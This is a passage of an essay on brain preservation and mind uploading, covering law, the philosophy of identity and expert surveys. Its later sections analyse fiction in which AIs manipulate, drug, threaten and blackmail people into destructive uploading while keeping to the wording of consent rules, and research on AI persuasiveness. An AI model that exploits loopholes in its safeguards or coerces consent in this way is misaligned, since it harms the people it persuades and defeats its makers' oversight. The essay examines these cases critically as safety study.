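German law allows assisted suicide more widely but makes preserving the brain much less practical. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that people have a right to end their lives with help from others, whether or not they are ill, provided that the decision is free and lasting, so Anna might qualify. But an assisted suicide counts as an unnatural death, so the police and a prosecutor must release the body before anyone can remove the brain.

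*Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient at the university hospital in Erlangen, a woman in her early fifties with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. She asked to donate her organs and have her brain preserved after an assisted suicide at home. The hospital could not take her vital organs because the law made no provision for it. Her body reached the cold room within six hours, but the autopsy began twenty hours after her death, far outside Nectome's limit. Staff soaked the brain in fixative for two weeks. Under the microscope they could still find synapses, but the tissue between the cells was full of holes. For two similar patients the wait was more than a day, and their brains had visibly begun to break down.

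The court's ruling protects a decision to end one's life, but some advocates of preservation say that a person has not really ended as long as the structure of the brain survives. This raises the question of whether the ruling covers someone who dies in order to be preserved. German and colleagues suggest that it should. If people may end their lives and let their brains decay, it is hard to see why they may not have their brains preserved instead. And if preservation really does avert death, the constitution's protection of life would seem to support it even more strongly.

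### Consenting to an open question

German and colleagues make a similar argument about consent. They say that a patient who can understand dying and leaving a brain to decay can also understand dying and having it preserved. That seems right about what happens to the body. The difficulty is with patients who would choose to die now only because they expect to come back. They understand death well enough, but their decision depends on a benefit that nobody can describe with any confidence.

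Before ordinary surgery, a doctor can say how many earlier patients recovered. Nectome can tell Ben how well pig brains kept their structure, but it has not revived any customers. Even if a revived customer said they had survived, that would not prove it. The specialists in the biostasis survey disagree about whether an emulation would count as genuine revival, so the person explaining the form to Ben might hold either view.

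In Erlangen, the staff gave the woman with ALS a choice between no donation, ordinary research donation and preservation, and recommended none of them. They told her that people speculate that it may one day be possible "to read out memories collected during a person's lifetime or to restore brain function". They were careful not to promise anything, but this statement doesn't address whether the one with the restored function would be her, which might be the question that matters most to her. One short sentence on a form would be enough to say that philosophers disagree about this.

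Song is less cautious, saying that Nectome has the evidence to show that "we preserve all the information that would be needed for revival." Even if the neuroscience is right, she is assuming that enough information brings a person back. On the biological view, the result would be someone else, however complete the record. A customer who takes her claim as a medical fact has accepted a theory of personal identity without noticing.

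Nectome does at least ask its customers for instructions. They can forbid destructive uploading, or allow it only after a hundred years or after a thousand other people have tried it and liked it. The last condition would give Ben some evidence about whether uploads enjoy their lives, but not about whether his upload would be him. Customers can also ask to be cremated if the company is about to lose control of their bodies, which gives them some protection against a captor. But a future owner could ignore these instructions.

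The same uncertainty affects decisions about treatment before death. Heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, would help keep the brain's vessels open for the preservation chemicals. It does nothing for a dying patient's symptoms and makes bleeding more likely. Heparin is part of the patient's treatment if preservation can save them, but otherwise the doctor has added a risk only to keep the brain in better condition after death.

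### Killed by bad philosophy

In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) argues that people who refuse preservation are making a fatal mistake. He tells the story of a man with a swollen artery deep inside his brain. Surgeons can reach it only with a deep-cooling operation, which real patients now survive, that would stop all his brain activity for an hour. The man has read that the self emerges from brain activity, so he decides that he could not survive the gap. He refuses the operation and dies a week later when the artery bursts. The operation later becomes routine, and his grown son concludes that bad philosophy killed his father. Hayworth expects our grandchildren to say the same of us for refusing preservation.

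Hayworth thinks the mistake comes from confusing two things we call the self. One is whatever we are experiencing at the moment, and the other is the huge store of memories, skills and habits in the brain's wiring. He says the first contains very little, although we feel that it contains something uniquely ours. Two people who stand in the same corner of a room have almost the same view. Someone who lost the ability to understand speech while hiking alone might not notice until somebody spoke to them. He compares the feeling of being fully present to the impression that we see everything in front of us sharply, when only a small patch in the centre is sharp and we move our eyes to see the rest. The stored part makes each of us different from other people, and a good enough scan would copy it.

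This is a good argument against looking for the self in a special feeling, but it does not show that a copy is the same person. Hayworth explains what makes John different from everyone else, whereas someone entering the scanner wants to know whether an exact copy of John would be John.

He tries to deal with this by imagining a perfect copying machine. Before using it, John agrees that it makes no difference which of the two resulting Johns a researcher pokes with a pin. Afterwards, the one who is going to be poked is afraid and the other is relieved. Hayworth takes this as proof that people are illogical about the self, since the two differ only in trivial ways and nothing physical ties either John more closely to his own future than to the other's. But each John is physically tied to his own future by a body that will still be there in ten minutes and will feel the pin if it is poked.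 One could as easily conclude that both Johns are reasoning well, and that the original John was too quick to say it made no difference.

The operation is also a poor guide to uploading, because the same brain stays in the same skull throughout. On almost any view of identity, the people who survived the operation were the same people who went in for it, so the son could learn that his father had been wrong. If Hayworth is wrong about uploading, nobody will make a similar discovery, because the uploads will be just as grateful to their doctors as they would be if he were right.

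Hayworth himself weakens the charge of error near the end of his essay, where he says that science gives us only facts and that each of us has to decide what to count as our true self. He thinks the facts leave two options, identifying with our memories or with a bare point of view that we share with everyone else, and that we can give weight to both. He does not consider identifying with the living animal. He may dislike that choice, but he has not shown that people who make it have their facts wrong.

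The man in the story should probably still have had the operation. He was likely to die without it, so he had little to lose even if his philosophy was correct. This argument rests on the odds, so it holds even if Hayworth's account of the self is false. But it doesn't apply to the other patient in the essay, a woman in 2110 who walks into a hospital, apparently in no danger, and lets the staff fill her with fixative, set her brain in resin and slice it up. If she is wrong about what she is, she too has died because of bad philosophy, and she has lost far more than a week of life.

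### Dying anyway and dying early

If Ben has already decided on an assisted death to avoid the last weeks of his illness, preservation need not shorten his life any further. He would have to pay the fee, lose some privacy, and perhaps give up the death at home he would have preferred. Even a slight chance of waking up might be worth that to him. Some evidence suggests that patients like him don't lose much time by choosing an assisted death. In the Netherlands, a quarter of deaths from ALS between 2012 and 2020 involved assisted dying, and overall survival was not significantly shorter for the patients who chose it than for those who didn't.

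Suppose instead that Ben would rather live until his natural death. To get Nectome's service, he must choose an earlier date. By the same kind of calculation as for the clinic's offer, one extra percentage point in his chance of a thousand good years is worth ten years, far more than he has left, so he should die as soon as a doctor would write the prescription. But he is certain to lose months of life, while the percentage point is a guess that may have come from the people selling the service. If he thinks an upload would be someone else, better preservation does nothing for his own survival and he should keep the months.

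People whose disease attacks the brain have the strongest reason to be preserved before it kills them. Each month of dementia destroys some of what a scanner would have recorded. Yet under Oregon's rule a patient with dementia must wait until she is expected to die within six months, and by then she will probably be unable to make the decision. In the early 1990s the mathematician Thomas Donaldson asked the Californian courts to let him be frozen before a brain tumour destroyed his mind, and they refused.

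German and colleagues distinguish people who die to end their suffering and also want preservation from people who die mainly to be preserved well, which some writers call "dying to live". For organ donation, they suggest that a patient should get approval for an assisted death before anyone discusses the organs, and that different staff should handle each decision, so that the wish to donate doesn't become the reason to die. This safeguard would be harder to apply to preservation. The woman in Erlangen agreed to have her brain preserved six months before she first told her doctors she wanted to die. There is no sign that one decision led to the other, but by then it was too late to separate them. For someone like Anna, who would die only to be preserved, there is no separate decision to approve. An assessor who left out preservation would find a healthy woman with no reason to die, while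 one who considered it would have to judge whether it was a good reason.

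## What philosophers, doctors and the public say when asked

Experts do not agree that an upload would be Anna, so an assessor judging her reason for dying could not rely on a consensus. Researchers have surveyed philosophers, neuroscientists, doctors and members of the public about uploading and brain preservation. Different questions covered whether the technology could work, whether the person would survive, and what people should be free to choose. A high figure for one of these is not evidence about the others.

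### Philosophers on the teletransporter and the upload

The best figures on survival come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which Chalmers ran with the philosopher David Bourget. They invited 7,685 academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey in October and November 2020 (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). One question was about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter. Of those who answered it, 40.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards "death", 35.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards "survival", and 24.8 per cent gave some other answer. That last group included the roughly 10 per cent of respondents who were undecided and the 7.5 per cent who thought, like Parfit, that there is no fact of the matter, according to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*.

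The survey asked about uploading separately. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* gives the wording as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Among respondents, 54.2 per cent chose death, 27.5 per cent survival and 18.4 per cent something else. Philosophers are almost evenly divided about the teletransporter, but about twice as many think a person would die in uploading as think the person would survive.

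The most likely reason for the difference is that some philosophers doubt an upload would be conscious, while few would doubt it of the replica on Mars. Only 33.0 per cent of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, and 67.1 per cent said that there is no understanding in Searle's Chinese room. When Bourget and Chalmers asked which groups have some conscious members, 39.2 per cent included future AI systems. Even so, *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, notes that philosophers' answers about uploading and the teletransporter are correlated. Most of those who expect to survive uploading therefore probably expect to survive the teletransporter too.

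Part of the gap could come from who answered. Everyone got the teletransporter question, but only a random sixth of the respondents, about 300 people, were assigned the uploading question. The rest of the 1,017 who answered it had volunteered for extra questions. If the random sixth had chosen death only as often as philosophers did for the teletransporter, about 60 per cent of the volunteers would have had to choose it. That is possible, but there is no obvious reason why volunteers would choose death so much more often. The word "replaced" may also have led some respondents to imagine a gradual operation and others a scanner. Chalmers is more confident about surviving the gradual operation.

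A philosopher's general theory of identity does not settle their answer about the machine. In the survey, 705 philosophers supported the psychological view but only 555 said that the traveller survives, so at least 150 supporters of that view did not say so. Some of them may hold Parfit's narrow version, which requires the living brain.

Respondents who answered "death" would not necessarily refuse to be uploaded. A follower of Parfit could give that answer and still agree to the procedure, but nobody asked about that. Also, 41.3 per cent said they would not choose immortality, so some who expect to survive uploading may not want the thousand years. Only 12.7 per cent supported hedonism, the theory of well-being on which an upload's life looks best.

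Bourget and Chalmers say that philosophers' opinions might be a guide to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on it, but they do not claim that it does. Their data make convergence seem unlikely soon. Among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions moved by less than two percentage points.

The 27.5 per cent figure is a share of philosophers, and it would be the same if every one of them were certain, so Anna can't simply use it as her own chance of surviving. If she did, and left aside the risk of captivity, the earlier calculation would imply that she should upload if tomorrow were her only opportunity and wait if she could, and that Ben should accept. It would be better for her to treat the figure as a reason to be less sure of whichever answer she started with. Agar made a similar point against Levy, and it applies equally to someone who is certain that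 the scanner kills.

### Memories in a preserved brain

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists a more technical question between August and October 2024. The question was what someone could in theory recover from a laboratory animal's brain after successful aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, the method Nectome sells. The same researchers surveyed 334 American doctors in October 2025 for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026). They asked the doctors to imagine an elderly patient preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, with scans and biopsies showing a brain intact down to its synapses.

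| Who answered | What they gave the chance of | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists | Decoding at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain | 41% |
| Neuroscientists | Making an emulation that reproduces the animal's memory behaviour, using recordings from other animals of the species | 40% |
| Neuroscientists | Making such an emulation with recordings from that animal's own brain cells | 62% |
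| Doctors | Enough information about memory and personality remaining that reviving the patient may be possible | 25.5% |

Few neuroscientists may hold the 41 per cent estimate themselves, because their answers to that question formed two clusters, one around 10 per cent and the other around 75. They also tended to expect their colleagues to give estimates close to their own, so many probably don't realise how divided the field is. Researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory gave a lower median than the others, 30 per cent against 50, though the difference could be due to chance. Only about one in fourteen of the scientists invited from a large neuroscience conference replied, and only about one in eight of the memory specialists.

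The jump from 40 to 62 per cent matters to Ben, because nobody could record from more than a small fraction of his brain cells before he died. He would also have a long wait, since the median neuroscientist gave even odds that a human emulation would exist by 2125. That is about 75 years after Schons's optimistic estimate and around when Nectome's planned storage fund would run out.

These percentages are very weak evidence about survival. The researchers told the neuroscientists to disregard philosophical questions and defined an emulation by its internal causes and behaviour, so a neuroscientist who thought every emulation would be unconscious could still have answered 100 per cent. The doctors' question contained the word "revive", which leaves more room for doubts about identity, but such doubts appeared in only 23 of nearly 1,500 written comments. One doctor wrote, "It's very difficult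 to restore something we don't understand". Most of the other commenters either put the problem aside or did not think of it.

In the physician survey, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the doctors' figure of 25.5 per cent with emergency medicine, where about 22 per cent of people who receive resuscitation after a cardiac arrest outside hospital live long enough to be admitted. The comparison makes preservation look better than it should, because the 22 per cent comes from counting patients and the 25.5 per cent from doctors' guesses. They acknowledge the difference, but elsewhere they call the doctors' figure an estimate of "revival success", although they asked only whether revival might be possible. Kendziorra also works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the subject.

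Of the doctors surveyed, 70.7 per cent would let a colleague prescribe heparin to a dying patient purely to improve the preservation, and 11.7 per cent would not. 44.3 per cent thought it should be legal to start the preservation before the heart stopped if the patient had chosen an assisted death and was already unconscious from the drugs, while 28.8 per cent disagreed. More of the doctors found future revival implausible (47.0 per cent) than plausible (27.9 per cent), so some were evidently willing to help patients try for a revival that they themselves thought unlikely.

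### Practitioners asked about their own revival

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports a survey of researchers, clinicians and others who work on preserving the dying for later revival. Of the 46 people invited, 22 filled in the questionnaire between April and June 2025. On average, they gave emulation a 62 per cent chance of ever being technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. They gave rebuilding the tissue molecule by molecule a 53 per cent chance, and repairing the cells in place 23 per cent.

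They then considered whether the best possible emulation would revive them, with their experience continuing. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would, and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected that it would not. So 16 of the 22 (73 per cent) gave a favourable answer, compared with 27.5 per cent of philosophers.

Some of that difference must come from who enters the field. Someone convinced that a scan kills has less reason to spend a career preserving brains, although some people in the field hope to repair the original tissue instead of scanning it. The question was also slightly odd, because respondents with no interest in being preserved had to guess how an acquaintance who had signed up would answer. The same report mentions an earlier survey of people interested in cryonics, in which only about half thought an emulation would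 be them in the ways that matter.

The five sceptics are the most useful part of the result for Ben, because a practitioner can consistently believe that emulation will probably work and that it would do nothing for the person who paid for it. If such a practitioner told him that emulation had a 62 per cent chance, he would need to ask whether that was the chance that it would work or the chance that it would do him any good.

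One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an uploading enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while a faithful emulation of a sceptic might be distressed to learn that it was an emulation. The results of a future survey of uploads would therefore tend to reflect the originals' beliefs, and most of the originals would presumably have volunteered to be uploaded.

### What the public would allow

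Most surveys of the public have been about cryopreservation and have not mentioned running the brain on a computer. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) covered 1,487 Americans. Three-quarters had heard of cryopreservation, 20 per cent were interested in signing up, and 6 per cent said they had decided to be preserved. Saying yes in an online survey takes no commitment, however. Six per cent of American adults would be some 15 million people, but only about 3,100 Americans have made arrangements.

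*Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) reports similar interest among 249 Swiss adults in March and April 2025. About 20 per cent had signed up or were interested, although only 15.7 per cent thought cryopreservation had a good chance of working. Some people therefore seem to prefer a poor chance to none, as Gäb's dying patient does.

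In the Swiss survey, 86.7 per cent regarded professionally performed cryopreservation as a matter of personal choice, but the only other option was to call it a violation of common decency. When the same people were asked whether it should be illegal, 38.9 per cent said no, 16.4 per cent said yes, and 44.6 per cent had no view either way. The researchers work for organisations that promote or provide preservation, and they told participants in the introduction that a well-preserved brain might let future scientists restore "memories and consciousness". Participants could not tell from this whether the restored person might be a copy.

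### The scientist who wakes up inside a computer

The psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues in Finland have studied moral reactions to uploading itself. Their 2018 paper, *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, tried to separate the effects of disgust, concern for purity and familiarity with science fiction. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who cared strongly about moral purity, were more likely to condemn uploading, and science fiction fans were more likely to approve. According to the extracts in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, a LessWrong post, older people condemned it more, and differences in personality and values did not explain the results. People who were more anxious about death approved more.

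Later work found more approval of mind uploading among people who score high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. The link with sexual disgust has appeared repeatedly, but Laakasuo told PsyPost that his team "cannot make heads or tails" of it (*The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, 2021).

In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,007 people online and gave them a story about a researcher who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his neurons one at a time and copy his brain's functions onto a computer. Then they shut down, his body collapses, and he wakes up in the computer. Participants rated statements such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct way" from 1 to 7. Average approval was 4.58 among those who thought the conscious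 personality ends with the body, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in an afterlife.

People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less, but the correlation was only −0.19, which explains less than 4 per cent of the variation in approval. Laakasuo and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory. All the group averages were close to the middle of the scale, far from total acceptance or outright condemnation.

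Even if critics of uploading are squeamish, they may still be right, because a person can reach a correct conclusion for a bad reason. And if an odd psychological cause did discredit a judgement, it would discredit the advocates' judgement too, since fear of death, science fiction and Machiavellianism are all associated with approval of uploading. So the arguments about survival still need answering.

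These studies cannot show whether ordinary people think an upload is the same person, because in the story participants were given, the researcher wakes up in the computer. Participants judged the morality of a procedure that had already succeeded. The procedure was also closer to gradual replacement than to slicing and scanning.

Laakasuo and colleagues had the body die in their story so that participants would not think about two copies of one mind. This leaves out the comparison that matters most for the branch-line argument. No published experiment seems to have varied only whether the original is destroyed. One group of participants could read that the scan kills the researcher at once, another that he walks away unharmed, and a third that he lives for an hour and then dies. The upload's experience would be the same in every version. Each participant would say separately whether the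 researcher had survived and whether he had been wise to agree to the scan. If people called the upload the researcher only when no body was left, their judgments would fit Nozick's theory. They might even prefer the version that kills him at once, because no original would be left to object.

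## An AI that talks people into uploading

An AI with the goal of uploading people would try harder than a survey does to change what they think about uploading, especially if its makers had forbidden it to act without consent. Two pieces of fiction that people use in debates about AI safety, a long story about a computer game and a short dialogue on the forum LessWrong, show what might happen next.

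### The consent rule in "Friendship Is Optimal"

"Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, borrows its setting from the *My Little Pony* cartoons. According to the plot summary on the wiki TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game, and Hanna, the head of the studio, builds an AI to run it. The AI, CelestAI, looks like the cartoon's Princess Celestia, and its only goal is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. It can do this far better if people live inside the game, so it invents a form of uploading that destroys the body, and it sets out to get every human to "emigrate".

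CelestAI has to obey only the exact wording of Hanna's safeguards. It needs a person's consent to upload them and again to alter their mind afterwards, it may not coerce anyone, and it may tell the studio's employees only what it believes to be true. But a person consents by saying the right words, however little they understand and whatever state they are in, and the definition of coercion does not cover arranging someone's life so that they end up agreeing. CelestAI openly defends putting people in situations where "by their own choices, they increase the likelihood that they'll upload".

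CelestAI approaches each person differently. David is a lonely student who has fallen for Butterscotch, a pony in the game, and CelestAI plays on his failures with women. Lars works for the studio, cares about money and finds ponies girlish. CelestAI gets him to one of its centres and serves him a virtual beer, and the story hints that it also injects alcohol into his blood. He agrees while drunk. Other people need little persuading. Many of the first to upload are terminally ill, and one is a girl running away from an abusive mother.

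Each departure also makes life worse for those who stay. People with essential but unpleasant jobs emigrate, and Lars complains that there is less and less to buy with his money. Refusing becomes harder every year, so CelestAI does not have to threaten anyone. Almost everyone eventually agrees. The last man on Earth dies without uploading, and CelestAI then turns the planet and much of the universe into computers, destroying any life that does not meet its definition of human.

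Someone could prefer a world where nobody uploads to one where everybody does, and still have good reason to upload once most of their friends and all the doctors have uploaded. Their consent would be genuine in one sense, but they never agreed to the change that made uploading their best remaining option.

After uploading, Lars spends a miserable month as a pony before asking CelestAI to alter his mind so that he will enjoy it. He then complains that it could have spared him the month by arranging for him to want the alteration sooner. CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it had arranged the month to get him to make the request, which still met the rule.

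### B and his copy

The dialogue was written for readers who thought CelestAI's world was a happy ending, or would be with a better-designed AI, so its AI is weaker and better behaved than CelestAI. Its makers have "boxed" it, limiting what it can do in the outside world. It obeys explicit commands, tells no white lies, and cannot touch a man called B without his permission. It offers to upload people in line with something like their extrapolated volition, roughly what they would want if they knew more.

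B agrees to go to "Paradise", then reconsiders when the AI mentions that the process will destroy his brain. He is not sure that he trusts the AI, or that the upload would be entirely him, and asks for an alternative. The AI scans him with a device that does no damage. A week later it returns to show him his copy on a screen, and B is delighted and a little envious.

The AI then says it will kill the B it is talking to and use his atoms to improve the simulation. The resources he would consume over the rest of an ordinary life could give his copy aeons of happiness, so the AI urges him to be selfish and agree. The copy is begging him to agree too. B refuses, and the AI accepts that it cannot kill him. However, it mentions that his neighbour has "mercifully" killed his own wife to provide for the couple's copies, and that no jury would have convicted him given his state of mind.

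B orders the AI to do nothing more to persuade him. The AI agrees but asks to make a prediction, and B lets it. It says that another AI came into existence inside the simulation one second before his order. It predicts that this other AI has refrained from creating a place where B's copies can be hurt if and only if B agrees to die. The dialogue ends with the AI assuring B that he will comply, because "All the copies did."

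The last line suggests that the AI knows because it has a working model of B's brain and can test a threat on copies of him before using it on him. B gave the AI this advantage by agreeing to the scan, which had seemed the cautious choice.

### Whose wishes the AI is satisfying

The dialogue traces the trouble to conflicting wishes. B freely chose to be uploaded but now wants to live, and his copy wants the resources in his body. The AI gives the copy's wishes more weight because a simulated man gets more welfare from the same resources, and it counts B's earlier choice in the copy's favor. It can therefore obey every command B gives while working against what he now wants. The dialogue suggests that probably only a Stoic sage has a complete and consistent set of preferences, so the same thing could happen to any of us. Engineers could not avoid the hard questions about value by telling an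 AI to find out what people want and provide it.

I would be misleading to call B as inconsistent as this makes him.

B objected when he learned that uploading would destroy his brain, and he objects for the same reason a week later. He agreed only to a scan that would leave him alive, but the AI treats this as agreement to the whole arrangement. The real conflict is between B and his copy, who have led separate lives since the scan, like the two men in Parfit's branch-line case. The AI kills one to benefit the other, so "be selfish" is an odd description of what it is asking for.

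B makes things harder for himself by treating the copy as himself while the news is good. He asks whether "he / me" is happy, and disowns the man on the screen only when he hears what the man's happiness will require. The author suggests that people could avoid this position by refusing to be simulated, or by not counting a simulation as themselves. The second policy answers the appeal to selfishness but does not remove the threat, because B could think of his copies as strangers and still be horrified that someone might torture them.

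The author also suggests becoming immune to "evidential blackmail". The second AI, if it exists, has already acted on a prediction of B's choice, so agreeing now cannot protect anyone. It would only be evidence that the copies are safe, which gives B no reason to agree if he judges an act solely by what it causes. The first AI says it chose its threat by multiplying the chance that B will comply by the welfare it expects to get from his body, and finding that the result beat the alternatives. If B were certain to refuse, the threat would gain it nothing. But he would already have to be someone who would refuse, because the AI can check its copy of him to see whether he is bluffing.

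### Readers who would accept the outcome

Some readers see nothing to fix. A friend of the author's said that someone who has been uploaded should not want to also keep living in the physical world, since that would waste resources. The view is consistent, and a person who really held it before the scan could have told the AI so, but B never held it.

Others defend the ending of "Friendship Is Optimal". One commenter on the dialogue would choose CelestAI's world over the present one, but denies that it is the best possible world. The writer Gwern reports in *MLP* that readers split about evenly between seeing a utopia and a horrifying dystopia, and that a typical reaction was that it would be hell but still better than today's world. Eldraeverse's *Friendship is Optimal* (2016), a post on a science fiction site, describes humanity as absurdly lucky compared with what careless builders of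 such an AI could expect, but calls for "rather tighter consent rules".

These readers are mostly judging how the uploads' lives go. A reader can admire those lives and still think CelestAI wronged Lars by getting him drunk. The favourable verdict also assumes that the people in the game are the same people who entered the centres. On the biological view, CelestAI has killed nearly everyone on Earth and filled the game with contented replicas.

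The commenters disagreed about this too. One compared a destructive upload to falling asleep and waking up, and another to falling asleep and never waking up. A third imagined a man in a simulation that deletes and copies him every midnight. The man drinks heavily because he expects someone else to have the hangover, and the next day he wakes up with it. This example doesn't settle the question, because the man with the hangover would feel the same whether or not he was the one who drank. Another commenter feared that enough clever people would convince themselves that continuity does not matter, and that everyone would die as a result, which could happen even without an AI's help.

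### How persuasive AI is now

In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), Iceman complained that nobody had built anything like CelestAI. No existing system had a single formal goal that it followed to conclusions its makers would reject, and he did not think any of them was really an agent. AI systems have since become much more capable of acting on their own. A persuasive AI does not need a goal like CelestAI's anyway, because a company that sold uploads could instruct an ordinary model to recruit customers.

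The best evidence on how well this might work is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. In four experiments, people or AIs tried to persuade 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about fourteen minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

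The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI models moved ratings 4.6 points further than they did. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

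In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. CelestAI, by contrast, persuades people by understanding exactly what each of them lacks.

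Deciding to enter a scanner is very different from taking part in these experiments. The participants had volunteered for online studies, risked at most a pound, and did not know their persuaders. A shift of about 13 points on a policy question does not suggest that an AI could get most healthy people to let it destroy their brains. People also care far more about staying alive than about most policies, and can ask a doctor or a relative for advice. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

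In other respects the experiments may understate the danger. Each conversation was short, and the AI could not change anyone's circumstances or rehearse on a copy of their brain. An adviser at a clinic might talk to Anna every day for a year. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### When a persuaded "yes" counts

Being much more persuasive than someone does not by itself invalidate their consent. A surgeon may talk a frightened patient into an operation by explaining accurately why she needs it, and the explanation makes her consent better informed. If Hayworth is right that people who refuse preservation are dying of a philosophical mistake, an AI that talked them out of that mistake would save their lives.

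B's case is easier to judge. If he gives in, it is to protect his copies from torture, and agreement under such a threat is not valid consent, even when the AI words the threat as a prediction. CelestAI mostly makes offers, which are harder to condemn. Getting Lars drunk clearly invalidates his agreement, but David is sober and lonely, and he may be happier in the game.

One thing wrong with David's consent is that CelestAI would have obtained it whether or not uploading was good for him. We usually treat a person's agreement as some evidence that a choice suits them, but a skilled enough persuader can make it worthless as evidence. Suppose uploading would be good for half the people who receive an offer. Left to themselves, 80 per cent of those it would benefit accept, and so do 20 per cent of the others. Uploading is then good for four out of five of those who accept. If an AI can get 99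 per cent of both groups to accept, uploading is good for only half of those who accept. That is the same proportion as among everyone who received an offer, so their agreement is no evidence that uploading suits them.

Consent also matters because the decision belongs to the person, who has a right to make it badly. But this right protects Anna's own judgement, and an adviser that chooses whatever words will produce a "yes" bypasses that judgement. So it matters whether the adviser would have told her to refuse if the facts had been different. The surgeon would have done so. CelestAI could sometimes advise against uploading, since its goal concerns people's values, but it would judge those values by its own measure. A clinic's sales model would have no reason to advise against uploading.

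Anna cannot easily protect herself by asking whether she feels well informed. In the experiments, participants' sense of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones, and they could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. They could have looked the claims up later, but Anna could not check an AI's assurance that she will wake up as the upload.

Timing matters because the scan is irreversible. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the appeals for Save the Children, people who had talked to the AI were no longer detectably more generous with a new £1 bonus, but the charity still had the money from the first one. A person who is scanned on the day of the conversation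 acts when the persuasion is strongest, and cannot undo the decision if the effect later fades.

A clinic could therefore require Anna to wait several months after her last contact with the adviser, and then to ask again without prompting. Germany's constitutional court similarly required a decision to seek assisted suicide to be lasting as well as free. The clinic could also limit the adviser to short, slow messages, and give Anna an equally capable adviser that argues against uploading. None of this guarantees a wise decision. The slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as trained debaters, and hearing both sides might just confuse Anna more. But if she still wanted to go ahead, her agreement would be much better evidence of what she thought.

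These precautions work only if the adviser does not change Anna's circumstances. CelestAI would let her wait six months, because more of her friends would have uploaded by then. Labelling the adviser as an AI would probably not help much either, since earlier research found that such labels do not make messages less persuasive. Ben, who has six months to live, may not have time to find out whether he would change his mind.

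## An AI built on the assumption that a copy is the person

CelestAI manipulates people because it has a goal they do not share. An AI whose only goal was to benefit people could do just as much harm if it assumed the pattern view and that view was false. It would sincerely recommend uploading, which would kill everyone who took its advice.

A contributor to LessWrong described this danger in a post aimed at the forum's AI researchers. The author thought most of them assumed that engineers would eventually make uploads good enough for people to value them as they value themselves, and that we would know enough about the brain to recognise when this had happened. Even if either assumption were false, people might still build a "friendly" AI, meaning one whose goals are good for humanity. The AI could then share its makers' mistake, and when its makers checked its reasoning about uploading,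 they would find what they expected and approve it.

An AI that is sure uploading saves lives has strong reason to encourage it and little reason to work on keeping bodies alive. In the mildest outcome the author imagined, people go on dying much as they do now, but research on ageing has stopped because everyone thinks uploading has solved the problem. A later discovery in neuroscience might still expose the mistake. In a worse outcome, everybody uploads and humanity dies out believing it has succeeded, leaving no living human brain to study. In the worst, the uploads also lack some physical process that nobody knew was important, and so lack something that made human lives valuable.

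### Would a friendly AI find the mistake?

Several readers replied that any truly friendly AI would realise it might be wrong about uploading, gather evidence and avoid acting rashly. One added that our current opinions about identity won't matter once such an AI exists, because its builders will have made sure it can correct their philosophical errors.

In this reply, being friendly includes being good at philosophy, so a friendly AI finds the mistake by definition. Another participant pointed out that it is not easy to tell whether an AI is friendly in this sense before switching it on. In a separate discussion, someone suggested that people would easily notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and would refuse to give it power. People probably would notice if it argued badly, but they would be less likely to notice if it argued fluently for something they already believed.

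Other readers expected people to live and work with the first uploads for a long time before risking the whole population. One of them asked what an upload that passed every test could be missing, and how anyone knows they have it now if it is an essence that no test can detect. The reader compared this to worrying that astronauts lose their essence when they leave Earth's gravity. In answer to a related point, the author imagined a neighbour with a similar personality and background who is funnier, saner and healthier. Other people might think the neighbour an adequate replacement, but the author would still not want to die. This answer relies only on the ordinary thought that someone can be very like me, or better, without being me, so it doesn't require a hidden essence.

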